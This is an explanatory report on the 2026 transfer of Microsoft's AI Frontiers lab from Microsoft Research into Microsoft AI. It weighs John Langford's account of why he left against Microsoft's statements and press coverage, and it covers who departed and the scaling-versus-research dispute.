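# Researcher departures from Microsoft after the AI Frontiers lab moved into Microsoft AI in 2026

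## What were AI Frontiers, Microsoft Research and Microsoft AI?

AI Frontiers was a lab of about 50 people in Microsoft Research, the company's long-standing research organisation. In September 2026 Microsoft moved it into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own AI models. On 6 November John Langford, one of the lab's founders, announced in his blog post *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that he had left and that the lab was "over". He wrote that every other member of the founding leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion", but did not name them.

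Microsoft confirmed the move in a notice dated 14 September on the lab's web page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, and promised that the lab would pursue the same goals in Microsoft AI. It is not quite clear whether this contradicts Langford. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) pointed out that he did not specify whether "over" referred to the group he had helped to organise or to the broader lab, which Microsoft says will continue. Most of what is publicly known about why the lab was created and how it worked from day to day comes from him. He is well placed to describe it, but he is also a party to the dispute, so it helps to compare his post with Microsoft's own pages where they cover the same ground. They agree on the lab's size, its main projects and roughly when it moved.

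### Microsoft Research

The computer scientist Rick Rashid set up Microsoft Research (MSR) with Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold in 1991. For most of its history, MSR's task has been both to advance computing research and to contribute to Microsoft's products. Rob Knies, MSR's managing editor, described its existing labs this way in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, when MSR opened its thirteenth lab, in New York, in May 2012.

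Researchers had considerable freedom in how they did this. In a profile of Rashid eight years after the start, Microsoft credited him with an "open, academic-style environment in which researchers are free to pursue their interests", and with getting their work into nearly every product the company sold. Peter Lee, a later head of MSR, defended the arrangement in an interview for Scientific American's *How Microsoft's 1 Percenters Balance Basic Research with Short-Term Success*. Microsoft Research later summarised his three motives for doing basic research inside a company: an aspiration to advance human knowledge, a culture that relies on the ambitions of individual researchers, and a commitment to publish all results openly and work closely with academics.

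MSR therefore resembled a university department. A researcher picked a problem, worked on it alone or with a few colleagues, published the result, and hoped a product team would find a use for it. This description comes from the company's own accounts, which are old, so it is better evidence of MSR's tradition than of what every group there was doing by 2023. But Langford, who had been there for eleven years by then, describes much the same habits, and he thought they were no longer effective.

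### AI Frontiers

According to Langford, the trouble came with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. He says other research groups were now putting so much support and focus behind their projects that one person with a clever idea was likely to be late. Worse, that person's result was likely to be unconvincing, which Langford attributes to baselines.

A baseline is the ordinary model against which a researcher compares a new one. To show that a new way of training a language model is better, a researcher must train one model the new way and another the old way, and the second has to be about as good as an expert team could make it. Otherwise the new method may only be making up for faults that a better-built model would not have. Preparing the data, writing the training code and finding the computing time for the baseline takes a lot of work, even though the baseline contains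 no new idea. Langford thought a lone researcher could no longer do this work well enough to persuade anyone that an idea deserved to be taken further.

Langford writes that several colleagues thought the same, and that together they organised AI Frontiers as a lab within MSR. As it stood in July 2026, the lab's page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024), gave the founding date as October 2023 and called the lab "mission-driven". The page was meant to attract recruits and did not include Langford's criticism of the older way of working, but it described a remedy close to his, combining the freedom to pursue ambitious ideas with "focused, collaborative execution".

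Langford says that in practice the lab's direction came from "the messy middle" rather than from the top or the bottom. Some disagreements were hard to settle, and a shortage of computing power often held the work back severely. Still, his general impression was that the lab did pioneering work for its size, and more than its members could have done before. His most concrete example is the single code repository that AI Frontiers shared by default with all of MSR, which included a working system for training small models from scratch. Langford knew of at least four separate efforts to build such a system, and the other three teams had not opened their code to the rest of MSR. If he is right, the old habits were causing a fair amount of duplicated work, though only people inside the company could check his count.

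By mid-2026 the lab had grown to about its final size, which Langford puts at roughly 50 people. In July, two months before the move, Microsoft Research listed 53 people under "Team", including Langford, and another five as alumni. It named one leader, Ece Kamar, a corporate vice president and the lab's director.

Most of the lab's work concerned agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Four projects come up repeatedly in accounts of the lab:

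- AutoGen is an open-source software framework for building agents and coordinating their work.
- Phi is a family of small language models.
- Fara is a line of models that operate a computer on a user's behalf.
- Magentic-One is a system in which several agents cooperate on complex tasks of many kinds.

In its September notice, Microsoft Research also credited the lab with work on benchmarks, safety, and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

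Langford's own group, a smaller one in New York, worked on how to build and train the models that agents run on, rather than on agent research in the ordinary sense. He describes its aim as "developing new fundamental capabilities". In its papers, the group proposed a new training objective, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters as it learns) and a redesigned transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

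The New York research had fitted the lab's stated purpose more closely in earlier years. In 2024, Microsoft Research's *Mission of AI Frontiers* listed foundation models first, meaning large models that serve as the base for many applications. It promised innovation in "current architectures and learning signals", which is close to a description of what the New York researchers went on to do. Learning agents and evaluation came next on the list. Two years later, all three of the lab's declared research themes were about agents: making them learn and adapt over long tasks, making them reliable, and making them work well with people and one another. The wording of web pages is limited evidence, and in July 2026 Microsoft still counted model optimisation among the lab's achievements and included Dion, the forerunner of the New York optimiser, in its list of past work. Still, it seems that the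 group Langford speaks for was already somewhat outside the lab's declared focus before the move.

### John Langford

Langford's departure drew attention partly because of his background. According to his Microsoft Research profile, he earned a double degree in physics and computer science from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. His CV, *John Langford*, then lists a year at IBM, three at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and six at Yahoo! Research. He also co-wrote the 2003 paper on CAPTCHA, the familiar puzzles that websites use to try to tell people from programs.

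Much of Langford's later research concerns machines that learn from the consequences of their own choices. A news site that shows a reader one article finds out whether she clicks on it, but not whether she would have clicked on a different one. Learning from such partial feedback is called the contextual bandit problem, and a 2010 paper on news recommendation that Langford wrote with three colleagues won a best paper award. He built some of the resulting methods into Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning system of which he is the main developer. Its first public version appeared in 2007, according to EconoTimes.

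He joined Microsoft in May 2012 as a founding member of MSR's New York lab. The initial team of fifteen also included David Pennock and Duncan Watts, who had worked at Yahoo! as well. The four reasons he gave Knies for joining included MSR's tradition of supporting basic research and the prospect of collaborations that would yield products as well as papers. He also observed that at a company of Microsoft's size "successful research can be used many times across the company". His wish to see research used also recurs in his 2026 post.

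Outside Microsoft he has spent years helping to run the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. Langford lists himself as programme chair in 2012, general chair in 2016, president from 2020 to 2022 and treasurer since then. (The same CV still has him at Microsoft "present", which his post has overtaken.)

Langford's record makes it easy to overstate his role, and some of the coverage did. In *ضربة لأبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مؤسس AI Frontiers يغادر مايكروسوفت*, an Arabic-language report for the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, أمين (2026) called him the founder of AI Frontiers, which implies that he founded it alone. Langford writes that he set up the lab with "several other folks" who saw the problem as he did, and EconoTimes says more accurately that he "helped organize" it. The blogger Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *Closing AI Frontiers shows raw scale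 replacing research*, called him the group's "lead", but Kamar held that position. Microsoft listed Langford with the rest of the team, and his CV gives his rank as partner research manager, a senior post but not the directorship.

O'Shei went further and wrote that several founding researchers left alongside Langford. His only source is Langford's post, and the closest statement there is that the other founding leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion. That could mean they resigned, decided to resign later, or merely shared his low opinion of the new arrangement. The post doesn't establish how many people left with Langford or who they were.

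### Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI (MAI) is much younger than MSR, and its leaders came from Inflection, a startup that Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded in March 2022 as an "AI-first consumer products company". Inflection trained its own language models and used them to run Pi, a chatbot it marketed as a personal assistant with some emotional intelligence. Pi was about as capable as many of its rivals but attracted few users, at least in Britain. Inflection struggled to maintain or increase that number.

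These details come from *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA investigated because Microsoft had acquired most of what mattered in Inflection without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA concluded that this amounted to a merger, since a team with the right knowledge is at the core of any business that develops models or chatbots. It allowed the deal because it found no realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition.

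Satya Nadella (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, told Microsoft's staff on 19 March that the newcomers would form a new organisation, Microsoft AI, "focused on advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant. Suleyman became the division's chief executive, reporting to Nadella, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Nadella also put the existing teams for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser under Suleyman, along with a group working on generative AI.

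Microsoft AI (MAI) was at first a division for consumer products. The CMA likewise believed that the deal allowed the former Inflection team to continue its earlier plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. Microsoft still relied mainly on OpenAI for the most powerful models, and Nadella said in the same memo that this partnership remained the company's most important one. MAI had much larger ambitions by September 2026, when Microsoft Research described the division's focus as "humanist superintelligence" and called it a natural home for AI Frontiers.

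MAI's founders had some background in research. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, and Nadella credited Simonyan with leading work on some of the decade's biggest advances in AI, including AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. The division's remit also included "research" from its first day, although the word was attached to "consumer". Nadella did not move any part of MSR into MAI in 2024. He named the teams that would move and wrote that no other organisations would change. AI Frontiers, then five months old, stayed in MSR for another two and a half years.

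## How did AI Frontiers come to be moved into Microsoft AI?

In the ten months before the move, Microsoft changed MAI's purpose, its chief executive's role and who ran MSR. By September 2026, MAI was a far more plausible home for a research lab than it had been as a consumer division in 2024. This could help explain the move, but Microsoft does not seem to have said publicly who decided on it or why, and any link to the earlier changes is a guess.

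### MAI's turn to superintelligence

On 6 November 2025, exactly a year before Langford's post, Suleyman announced that MAI had formed a Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. His "humanist" version would stay under human control, with limits on its autonomy, and would tend to specialise in particular problems such as medical diagnosis.

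The announcement came a few days after Microsoft revised its agreement with OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change*, 2025). Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that MAI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He said Microsoft was now "free to pursue our own superintelligence" while still working closely with OpenAI.

Suleyman wanted the new team to be the world's best place "to research and build AI, bar none", and in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) he said he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". Microsoft already employed such people in AI Frontiers. An executive's statements while recruiting are weak evidence of what his organisation will reward later, but these do show that a research lab fitted MAI's stated aims.

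At this stage, Semafor reported, Suleyman still ran MAI's products as well. That changed on 17 March 2026, when Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot in one organisation. He put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had run product and growth at MAI, in charge of the Copilot experience, reporting to him rather than to Suleyman. In a memo that Microsoft published in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Suleyman told his staff that the new structure would allow him "to focus all my energy on our Superintelligence efforts" and to deliver models for Microsoft over the next five years.

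GeekWire described the change as Nadella "narrowing the role" of Suleyman, while Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) stressed the time he would gain for building models. Both accounts seem right. Suleyman gave up direct control of MAI's best-known product but kept some influence over it through a seat on a new Copilot leadership team and a secondary reporting line, or "dotted line", from Andreou. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) gave the same reporting lines on 1 October, so the arrangement was still in force after AI Frontiers arrived.

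The March memos also set out what Microsoft wanted from its own models. Nadella asked for better results on evaluations, lower running costs, progress on what business customers need, and "the next set of research breakthroughs". Suleyman also emphasized the cost of serving AI to very large numbers of users. AI Frontiers had spent years on small models that do more with less computing power, so its work again partly matched these goals.

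News came about a week later that Microsoft had hired Ali Farhadi to work under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. Farhadi had been chief executive of the Seattle-based Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where he expanded open-source AI development. By 27 August, when the news site GeekWire profiled him, he was head of the Superintelligence team.

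Langford blames MAI's "ex-Inflection leadership" and its belief in scaling, but Farhadi, who ran MAI's model-building team just before the move, had never worked at Inflection. In GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), Farhadi said that the next contests in AI would be about cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment, rather than simply building larger models. He also said that his team had put off much of its long list of worthwhile projects to keep a "laser focus on delivering on the main mission". A researcher with an unproven idea might have found that just as discouraging as a belief in scaling. Farhadi also reported to Suleyman, so his views may not have been decisive.

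MAI's own presentation in June was much closer to Langford's description. On 2 June the division announced seven new models for generating text, code, images and speech, and for transcribing speech. In its keynote, published as *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), it said that "Intelligence is now a function of compute" and that "the scaling laws are holding". Scaling laws are the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power, data and parameters that go into it. On the same day Suleyman called the organisation he was building a "hill-climbing machine" that would improve cycle after cycle through "more compute, better data, and sharper evaluation".

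That list does not include new architectures or new training objectives, the speciality of Langford's group in New York. Suleyman said that MAI had built every component of its system itself, including the architecture, and that it tested and measured everything it did, so MAI clearly did some research in the ordinary sense. But the keynote, given three months before the move, had already made clear where MAI expected most of its progress to come from.

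### A new head for Microsoft Research

On 11 March, six days before the Copilot reorganisation, GeekWire reported that Igor Tsyganskiy was replacing Peter Lee as head of MSR. Lee had led MSR since September 2022, so he was in charge when Langford and his colleagues set up AI Frontiers. He became president of Microsoft Science, which covers physical, biological and medical fields. He said the new role would reduce his management duties and leave him more time for technical work, starting with AI simulations of patients and laboratories for biomedical research.

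Tsyganskiy, who succeeded a former computer science professor as head of MSR, had been Microsoft's global chief information security officer since 2023 and kept that job. In his first public message, he called foundational research essential to Microsoft's success and said it was equally important to "translate these advances into real-world impact".

The remark doesn't show that the loss of AI Frontiers was coming, because MSR's leaders had been promising both basic research and useful products since the 1990s. Tsyganskiy had led the organisation for about six months when AI Frontiers left.

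Langford partly blames MSR's leaders. He writes that he would not be surprised by more such moves "until MSR leadership develops a will to effectively organize". He names nobody and does not say whether Tsyganskiy proposed the transfer, agreed to it or failed to prevent it.

### The move

There was little public sign over the summer that AI Frontiers was about to leave Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research's *Senior Researcher* (2026), a job advertisement from 23 June, offered a salary of up to $234,700 for work on agents for the lab in New York. On 10 July, Microsoft Research revised the lab's web page and still described it as part of Microsoft Research. The GeekWire profile of Farhadi, published only days before the move, did not mention AI Frontiers. None of this shows when Microsoft made the decision, since companies usually keep reorganisations quiet until they happen and often neglect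 their web pages. But it suggests that people who applied to the lab in June had no way of knowing that it would soon belong to a different part of the company.

Langford dates the move to "early September". On 14 September, Microsoft Research announced on the lab's page that AI Frontiers "is now part of Microsoft AI" and would pursue the "same goal of frontier and cutting edge agentic and model research" there, "starting now". Microsoft Research described Microsoft AI as a "natural fit" because Microsoft AI focuses on humanist superintelligence and on systems that deal with real problems and serve people.

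This argument is fairly general, and it fits some of the lab's work better than the rest. Suleyman's definition of humanist superintelligence excludes systems with a high degree of autonomy, whereas the lab wanted agents that run for a long time and adapt as they go. The two aims are compatible, particularly as the lab also worked on making agents reliable and safe. But someone would still have had to decide how much independence MAI wanted its agents to have, and the notice did not cover that.

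Microsoft Research also changed how it described the lab's past. In July the page opened with the lab's founding inside MSR and listed Dion, the forerunner of the New York optimiser, among its earlier work. In September the notice had replaced the founding paragraph, and the achievements listed in it were nearly all agents, tools for agents and small models, with no mention of Dion. The writer may have wanted a shorter list, and the notice included a promise of "model research" as well as research on agents, so the omission is not evidence that Microsoft had decided to drop the New York work.

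Further down, the page kept its earlier description of how the lab worked, including the statement that it championed openness by publishing research and contributing to open source. It is unclear whether the lab could keep doing this in MAI. Farhadi told GeekWire that he was personally still "a big advocate of open source", but Microsoft had not open-sourced its most powerful models, and GeekWire saw no sign that it would do so soon. MAI did publish technical reports on its models in June and allowed outside developers to adjust the models' weights. Langford's many complaints about MAI do not include restrictions on publishing.

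### The case for merging

Langford accepts that the move "could make sense" on the surface. He writes that two AI organisations in one company can concentrate their efforts better if they join, and that each was ahead of the other in some areas, which he does not name. MAI was also much larger than his lab.

The two groups' published work supports this, at least for agents. In June 2026 AI Frontiers researchers listed a paper, subtitled "Scalable Learning Environments for Computer Use Agents", on a new version of Fara, their computer-operating model. That month MAI was promoting its own reinforcement learning environments, which it likened to gyms where a model practises a company's tasks and learns from the results. Both groups were therefore building practice environments for agents, as well as relatively small models that could act as agents. They might have saved each other a good deal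 of work by sharing what they knew.

Microsoft's teams may also have duplicated work on systems for training models. Suleyman was proud that MAI had built its own. Langford does not say whether he counted it among the separate efforts, but a company that wanted fewer of them could reasonably have started by putting the people building them in the same division.

Access to more computing power is another plausible argument for the move, although Langford doesn't make it and it isn't in the notice. Langford says a shortage of computing power had often held AI Frontiers back. MAI had a new cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips running by November 2025, and in March Suleyman told his staff that their long-term plan for computing at the largest scale was "locked". A lab that joined MAI might have hoped for a share. Whether AI Frontiers got more computing power after the move is not public.

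These arguments are strongest for the agent research, which was most of the lab's work. They are weaker for the New York group, which was working on a new kind of transformer. Microsoft AI plans to improve the existing kind with more data and computing power, so the group's work didn't duplicate anything there, but it did compete for the same people and machines. The move could therefore have been sensible for much of the lab and still bad for Langford's part of it.

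### Continuation or end?

According to the notice, the lab moved within the company and would continue its work. Langford writes that its members "did good work and were non-consensually reorged away", and that AI Frontiers is over. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the notice does not indicate whether anyone asked the staff, and Langford does not claim that all of the lab's projects stopped.

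The word "non-consensually" needs some explanation, because employers rarely ask for consent before they reorganise. Langford bases his complaint on what he calls the basic deal at MSR, "do good work and good things happen". Under that deal, a successful lab could expect to stay where it was, or at least to have a say in where it went. The notice and Langford's post both use "we" for the lab, but neither shows what everyone in it thought. The notice is unsigned, and Langford does not say how many of his colleagues objected. Kamar, the lab's director, may well have known about the transfer in advance or even favoured it. None of Kamar, Suleyman and Tsyganskiy appears to have commented publicly.

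Read most narrowly, "over" means that the organisation Langford helped to found no longer exists. That is largely a matter of definition, and Microsoft's notice supports it. The founders created AI Frontiers to change how MSR did research, and the lab is no longer part of MSR. If the other founding leaders have also left, as Langford's post may imply, the people who gave the lab its character are gone too.

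Langford's post doesn't support the broader reading that the work itself has ended. He sends good wishes to "the folks I leave behind" and says that there will be no internships "with the folks there" in the coming year, so he evidently believed that some of the staff were still in place. Before he left, he also found positions for the members of his own group as best he could, although he does not say where. O'Shei nevertheless reported, based on the post, that Microsoft had "dissolved" the lab. That word implies that Microsoft officially decided to end AI Frontiers, but neither Langford nor Microsoft has said so.

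There is also little evidence that the lab survived in more than name. The notice came nearly eight weeks before Langford's post and was only a statement of intent. EconoTimes found in mid-November that the lab's page still listed Kamar as its director, but the page may have gone two months without an update. New papers or software from a recognisable AI Frontiers team inside MAI would be better evidence.

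Microsoft has not said whether Nadella, Suleyman or Tsyganskiy initiated the transfer, or what problem it was meant to solve. Langford says there was "plenty of evidence" that MAI's leaders did not really want the lab. If he is right, someone else may have wanted the move, or MAI may have wanted only some of the staff. It is also unclear whether all of the roughly 50 people went, whether they could have chosen to stay in MSR, and whether the lab joined Farhadi's team or another part of MAI. Microsoft Research promised in its September notice to "share more exciting news on this transition soon", but none seems to have appeared by early December.

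## Who left, and where did they go?

Two departures from AI Frontiers are confirmed. Ece Kamar, the lab's director, left to become chief technology officer of Turing, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with training data. Turing (2026) announced the appointment on 1 September. John Langford announced on 6 November that he was leaving, but did not say where he was going.

This report counts a departure as confirmed if the person, the new employer or Microsoft has stated it, or if an established outlet has reported it with a named source. By that standard, the November reports of several exits add nobody to the list. The real number may well be higher, since Langford implied that the other founding leaders made much the same choice he did.

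| Name | Role | Date | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ece Kamar | Corporate vice president and director of AI Frontiers | New job announced 1 September 2026 | Chief technology officer, Turing | Turing |
| John Langford | Partner research manager and one of the lab's founders | Exit announced 6 November 2026 | Not stated | Langford |

Only Langford's exit clearly came after the move. (Peter Lee, the former head of MSR, was also leaving Microsoft that autumn, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, but he was not on the lab's staff.)

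### Ece Kamar

Kamar's new job became public thirteen days before Microsoft's notice that AI Frontiers had joined MAI. Turing said that she had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft, most recently leading the lab "at Microsoft Research". It did not mention MAI or say when she left Microsoft.

Langford puts the move in "early September", so Kamar had accepted another job either before it took effect or within a few days of it. Companies rarely hire a chief technology officer in a week, so she had probably decided during the summer. She may have known by then that the lab was going to MAI. Microsoft may also have moved the lab partly because its director was leaving, or the two events may have had little to do with each other.

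They make it unlikely that Kamar ever expected to run the lab inside MAI. Neither the notice from Microsoft Research nor Langford names a successor to lead the lab there. Whoever took over had to settle staff who had just lost their director into a much larger division.

Kamar left before Langford, but the lab's web page still listed her as director nearly eleven weeks after Turing had announced her appointment. EconoTimes repeated the listing, so its readers could reasonably have concluded that Langford had left and Kamar had stayed.

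At Turing, Kamar leads technology and research strategy for two businesses. One supplies leading AI labs with datasets, reinforcement learning environments, human experts and benchmarks, and the other helps large companies build and run agents. Turing said she would also shape new work on how agents collaborate with each other and with people, which was one of AI Frontiers' three research themes in July.

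Kamar's move to Turing is slightly at odds with Langford's account of what was wrong. Langford complains that in an organisation devoted to scaling, the main effort goes into "getting/making/refining data", which was a long way from his group's work. Such data is a large part of what Turing sells. Kamar may still have shared his view of MAI, but she evidently had no objection to working for a company that depends on other developers' demand for data.

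### John Langford

Langford's post doesn't give his last day. He writes of what he could not achieve "when I was in MAI", so he spent at least a short time in the new division, and about nine weeks at most. He also talked to people at MSR about going back, but decided against it and left Microsoft altogether.

His destination is unconfirmed. The closest thing to a hint is his remark that he is "quite fortunate" that many other people can see the value of research and innovation. It sounds as if he had offers, but it doesn't show that he had accepted one or that he was going to a company rather than a university. An EconoTimes article nine days later did not name a new employer.

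### How one exit became several

The claim that several founders left together comes from Langford's sentence about the "similar conclusion" of the other founding leaders. It directly follows his statements that he had left and that many people elsewhere valued research, so "conclusion" most naturally means the decision to leave. But he hedged with "seems", which suggests he was not certain about everyone, and he gave no dates or new employers.

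Two days later O'Shei wrote, without the "seems", that several founding researchers were leaving alongside Langford. That is wrong about Kamar, the only other founding leader whose exit is public, because Turing announced Kamar's appointment more than two months before Langford wrote.

The other reports made more careful, or at least narrower, claims on this point. أمين relied on Langford's blog and a post on X in which he called the episode difficult and painful. Dobler's (2026) headline for the German site Dr. Web, *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford*, attributed the news of the lab's end to Langford. Dobler's stated interest was what the reorganisation meant for companies that build with AutoGen, the lab's agent framework.

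EconoTimes did the most checking, but only with documents. It compared Langford's claims with Microsoft's page and looked up one of his papers and his record at ICML. The article quotes no interview with Langford, Microsoft or anyone else from the lab, and his is the only departure it mentions. EconoTimes missed Kamar's exit because the Microsoft page was out of date.

So the November coverage is not several independent reports of an exodus. Langford is still a good witness, because he worked with these people and would probably have known if they were leaving. Kamar, another founding leader, had indeed left, which also supports his account. But there is still no support for any particular number of departures, or for any name other than hers.

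### Who were the founding leaders?

Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024) helps a little to identify what Langford calls the "founding leadership team". The transcript, from an event on 30 January 2024, when the lab was about three months old, lists Kamar as managing director of AI Frontiers and Ahmed Awadallah as senior principal research manager there.

Kamar was therefore almost certainly one of the people Langford meant. Awadallah was plausibly another, since he was senior enough to represent the lab in public, but he could have managed researchers without being on its leadership team. The third speaker to discuss small language models on the panel, Sébastien Bubeck, was a vice president in a different group, Microsoft GenAI, and his appearance there doesn't show that he helped found the lab.

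The panel did not include every founding leader. Langford counts himself among them but was not on it, and others could have been absent for equally ordinary reasons. The only indication of the team's size is Langford's phrase "every other" member, which normally means at least two people besides himself. If he chose his words carefully, at least one founding leader in addition to Kamar had left or was inclined to leave by early November. The appearance of Awadallah's name in a transcript is not enough to conclude that it was him.

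### The rest of the lab

The best available baseline is Microsoft Research's July 2026 staff list, which put 53 people under "Team" rather than "Alumni". Three of them have account names beginning with "t-", which suggests they were interns, and one more was a guest. That leaves 49 regular staff.

Interns usually leave at the end of the summer, so their absence from a later list would not be evidence of low morale. A founding leader who left in 2024 or 2025 might not be on the July list. Someone listed under "Alumni" no longer belonged to the lab but could still work elsewhere in Microsoft.

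Kamar and Langford account for two of the 49, or about 4%. The loss was much heavier among the leaders, because the two were the director and a founder who managed his own research group. The other 47 may have stayed, moved within Microsoft or left without attracting attention, so these two departures don't show that the lab emptied out.

Eight of them were senior enough that another exit among them would matter a good deal: Awadallah, Saleema Amershi, Rafah Hosn, Neel Joshi, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, Siddhartha Sen, Adam Fourney and Aravind Rajeswaran. Langford's post, Microsoft's notice and EconoTimes don't mention any of the eight, and where they worked after the move is unconfirmed. The lack of mentions shouldn't count as evidence that they stayed, because a researcher might announce a new job only in a line on a personal page, and the coverage in November was too thin to pick that up.

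Several of the eight were closely involved in the agent work that Microsoft said would continue. In June, Microsoft Research listed fifteen authors for the paper on Fara-1.5, the latest version of the lab's computer-operating model. They included Awadallah and Rajeswaran, and thirteen of them were on the July staff list. SentinelBench, a benchmark for agents that monitor something over a long period, has eight authors, including Amershi, Hosn and Fourney. Seven of its authors were on the July list. Nineteen members of the lab co-wrote at least one of the two papers, but Kamar and Langford did not.

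Most of the people who had most recently done the research on the agent projects were not the two confirmed to have left. This is a modest reason to think the projects could have survived those departures, though Kamar's influence as director would not necessarily appear in a list of authors. What happened to the projects depended more on whether the other researchers stayed.

Later papers should help to show this, but the affiliations on them can be out of date. Researchers usually list the institution where they did the work, and a paper can take months to appear, so a Microsoft affiliation on a paper from October 2026 could belong to someone who had left in September. A new employer listed beside an author's name would be much stronger evidence, as would a new version of Fara from MAI with most of the same authors.

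### Who stayed?

No member of AI Frontiers is confirmed by name to have stayed in MAI or returned to MSR. The September notice from Microsoft Research lists no staff and dates from the first weeks of the new arrangement, when people who later resigned could still have been there.

The farewell in Langford's post implies that some colleagues were still there in early November, but not how many. The members of his own group are particularly hard to trace, because the positions he found for them could have been in MAI, in MSR, elsewhere in Microsoft or at another employer. Some of the New York researchers may therefore have left AI Frontiers without leaving Microsoft, and neither a count of resignations nor a list of MAI's staff would show that clearly.

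## Why did they leave?

Langford left because he thought MAI's leaders had no use for new research, and because he did not expect his work to fare better if he went back to MSR. His is the only detailed explanation in the coverage so far. Langford makes five claims:

1. MAI's leaders from Inflection believe in scaling and are "aggressively not research".
2. In an organisation that only scales, most of the work is gathering, making and refining data, which was far from what his group did.
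3. MAI did not really want the group.
4. He could not get new methods into use at MAI, or even seriously considered.
5. Returning to MSR would not have helped, because his research would have been even less likely to reach products from there and because good work no longer protected a group.

Outsiders can compare his claims about MAI's philosophy with the division's statements and hiring, and his claims about data with experiments on what improves models. Most of his other claims are about conversations and decisions inside Microsoft, and his word is the only evidence for these.

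He also had a more personal reason. He found the focus on scaling "misdirected and not fun", and describes research and innovation as his main interest. Someone with that interest might well leave MAI even if its strategy were right.

### MAI's attitude to research

"Aggressively not research" is too strong if it means that MAI does no research, since MAI published technical reports in June and has worked on its own architecture.

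MAI had also hired well-known researchers. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna joined Suleyman's Superintelligence Team while keeping their university positions. Hajishirzi led the institute's open-source language model OLMo, and Krishna specializes in models that handle images as well as text. Leaders who were hostile to research as such would probably not have recruited them, and the three would probably not have accepted.

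But Langford probably meant something narrower. His group wanted to invent new training objectives and new kinds of transformer. A company can employ excellent researchers and still ask them to spend their time choosing data, combining methods that others have proved, and measuring results. Farhadi's remark that his team had put off many worthwhile projects fits this reading, as does the emphasis on computing power in MAI's June keynote.

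However, Suleyman said in 2025 that he wanted people who could do more fundamental research, and in March 2026 Nadella asked MAI for research breakthroughs. Langford arrived about six months after that request, when the Allen Institute researchers had already joined or were about to. Either their hiring had not changed the division's priorities much, or he was judging the division by the people above them.

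MAI's technical reports cannot settle the matter. They describe the methods that went into a finished model and rarely cover the ideas a team declined to try, which are what Langford is complaining about. On the public record, MAI does research that serves its next model, and its leaders expect most progress to come from computing power, data and evaluation. Only people inside the division can know whether its leaders would fund riskier work.

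### Data as the main work

Langford's remark about data follows partly from logic. An organisation that doesn't plan to change how its models work can still give them more computing power and better data. Adding computing power takes a lot of money but relatively few researchers, so most researchers end up working on data.

This may be a good use of their time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure the separate contributions of better data and better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using 2025 data instead of 2019 data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while six years of improvements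 in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The two gains were also largely independent. The sum of the effects of data and design explained 88% of the variation in scores. A team could therefore get most of the benefit of better data without changing the architecture, which suits MAI. But a better architecture should also keep its advantage as the data improves, so a company that neglects architecture gives up that advantage.

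Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think it mainly made much larger training runs possible by preventing the failures that occur as models and computer clusters grow. Their runs were tiny by current standards, and clean data probably matters more for a small model, which has little capacity to spare. They also covered only public methods for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The study is good evidence that work on data has improved models, but much weaker evidence about what a large developer should do next.

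The model recipe they used for 2025 was OLMo 2, from the project that Hajishirzi led. So MAI had hired someone who knew the best public methods of model design very well, which makes it less likely that the division was ignorant of such research, although applying those methods is a different job from looking for new ones.

Work on data can itself be research. Building one of the newer collections required training a classifier to predict which text would improve a model, then testing whether it did. AI Frontiers had done a lot of this kind of work. AgentInstruct, which Microsoft Research lists first among the lab's achievements, is a method for generating training data, and the Phi models became known for their use of synthetic text. So Langford's complaint fits the New York group much better than the whole lab. O'Shei stretched the complaint further when he wrote that the new mandate had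 also displaced work on agent frameworks like AutoGen, which Langford mentions only as an example of what the lab had done.

### The case for scaling

Langford concedes to MAI that bigger models make better predictions and that, for a business, returns to scale are "far more predictable" than returns to research.

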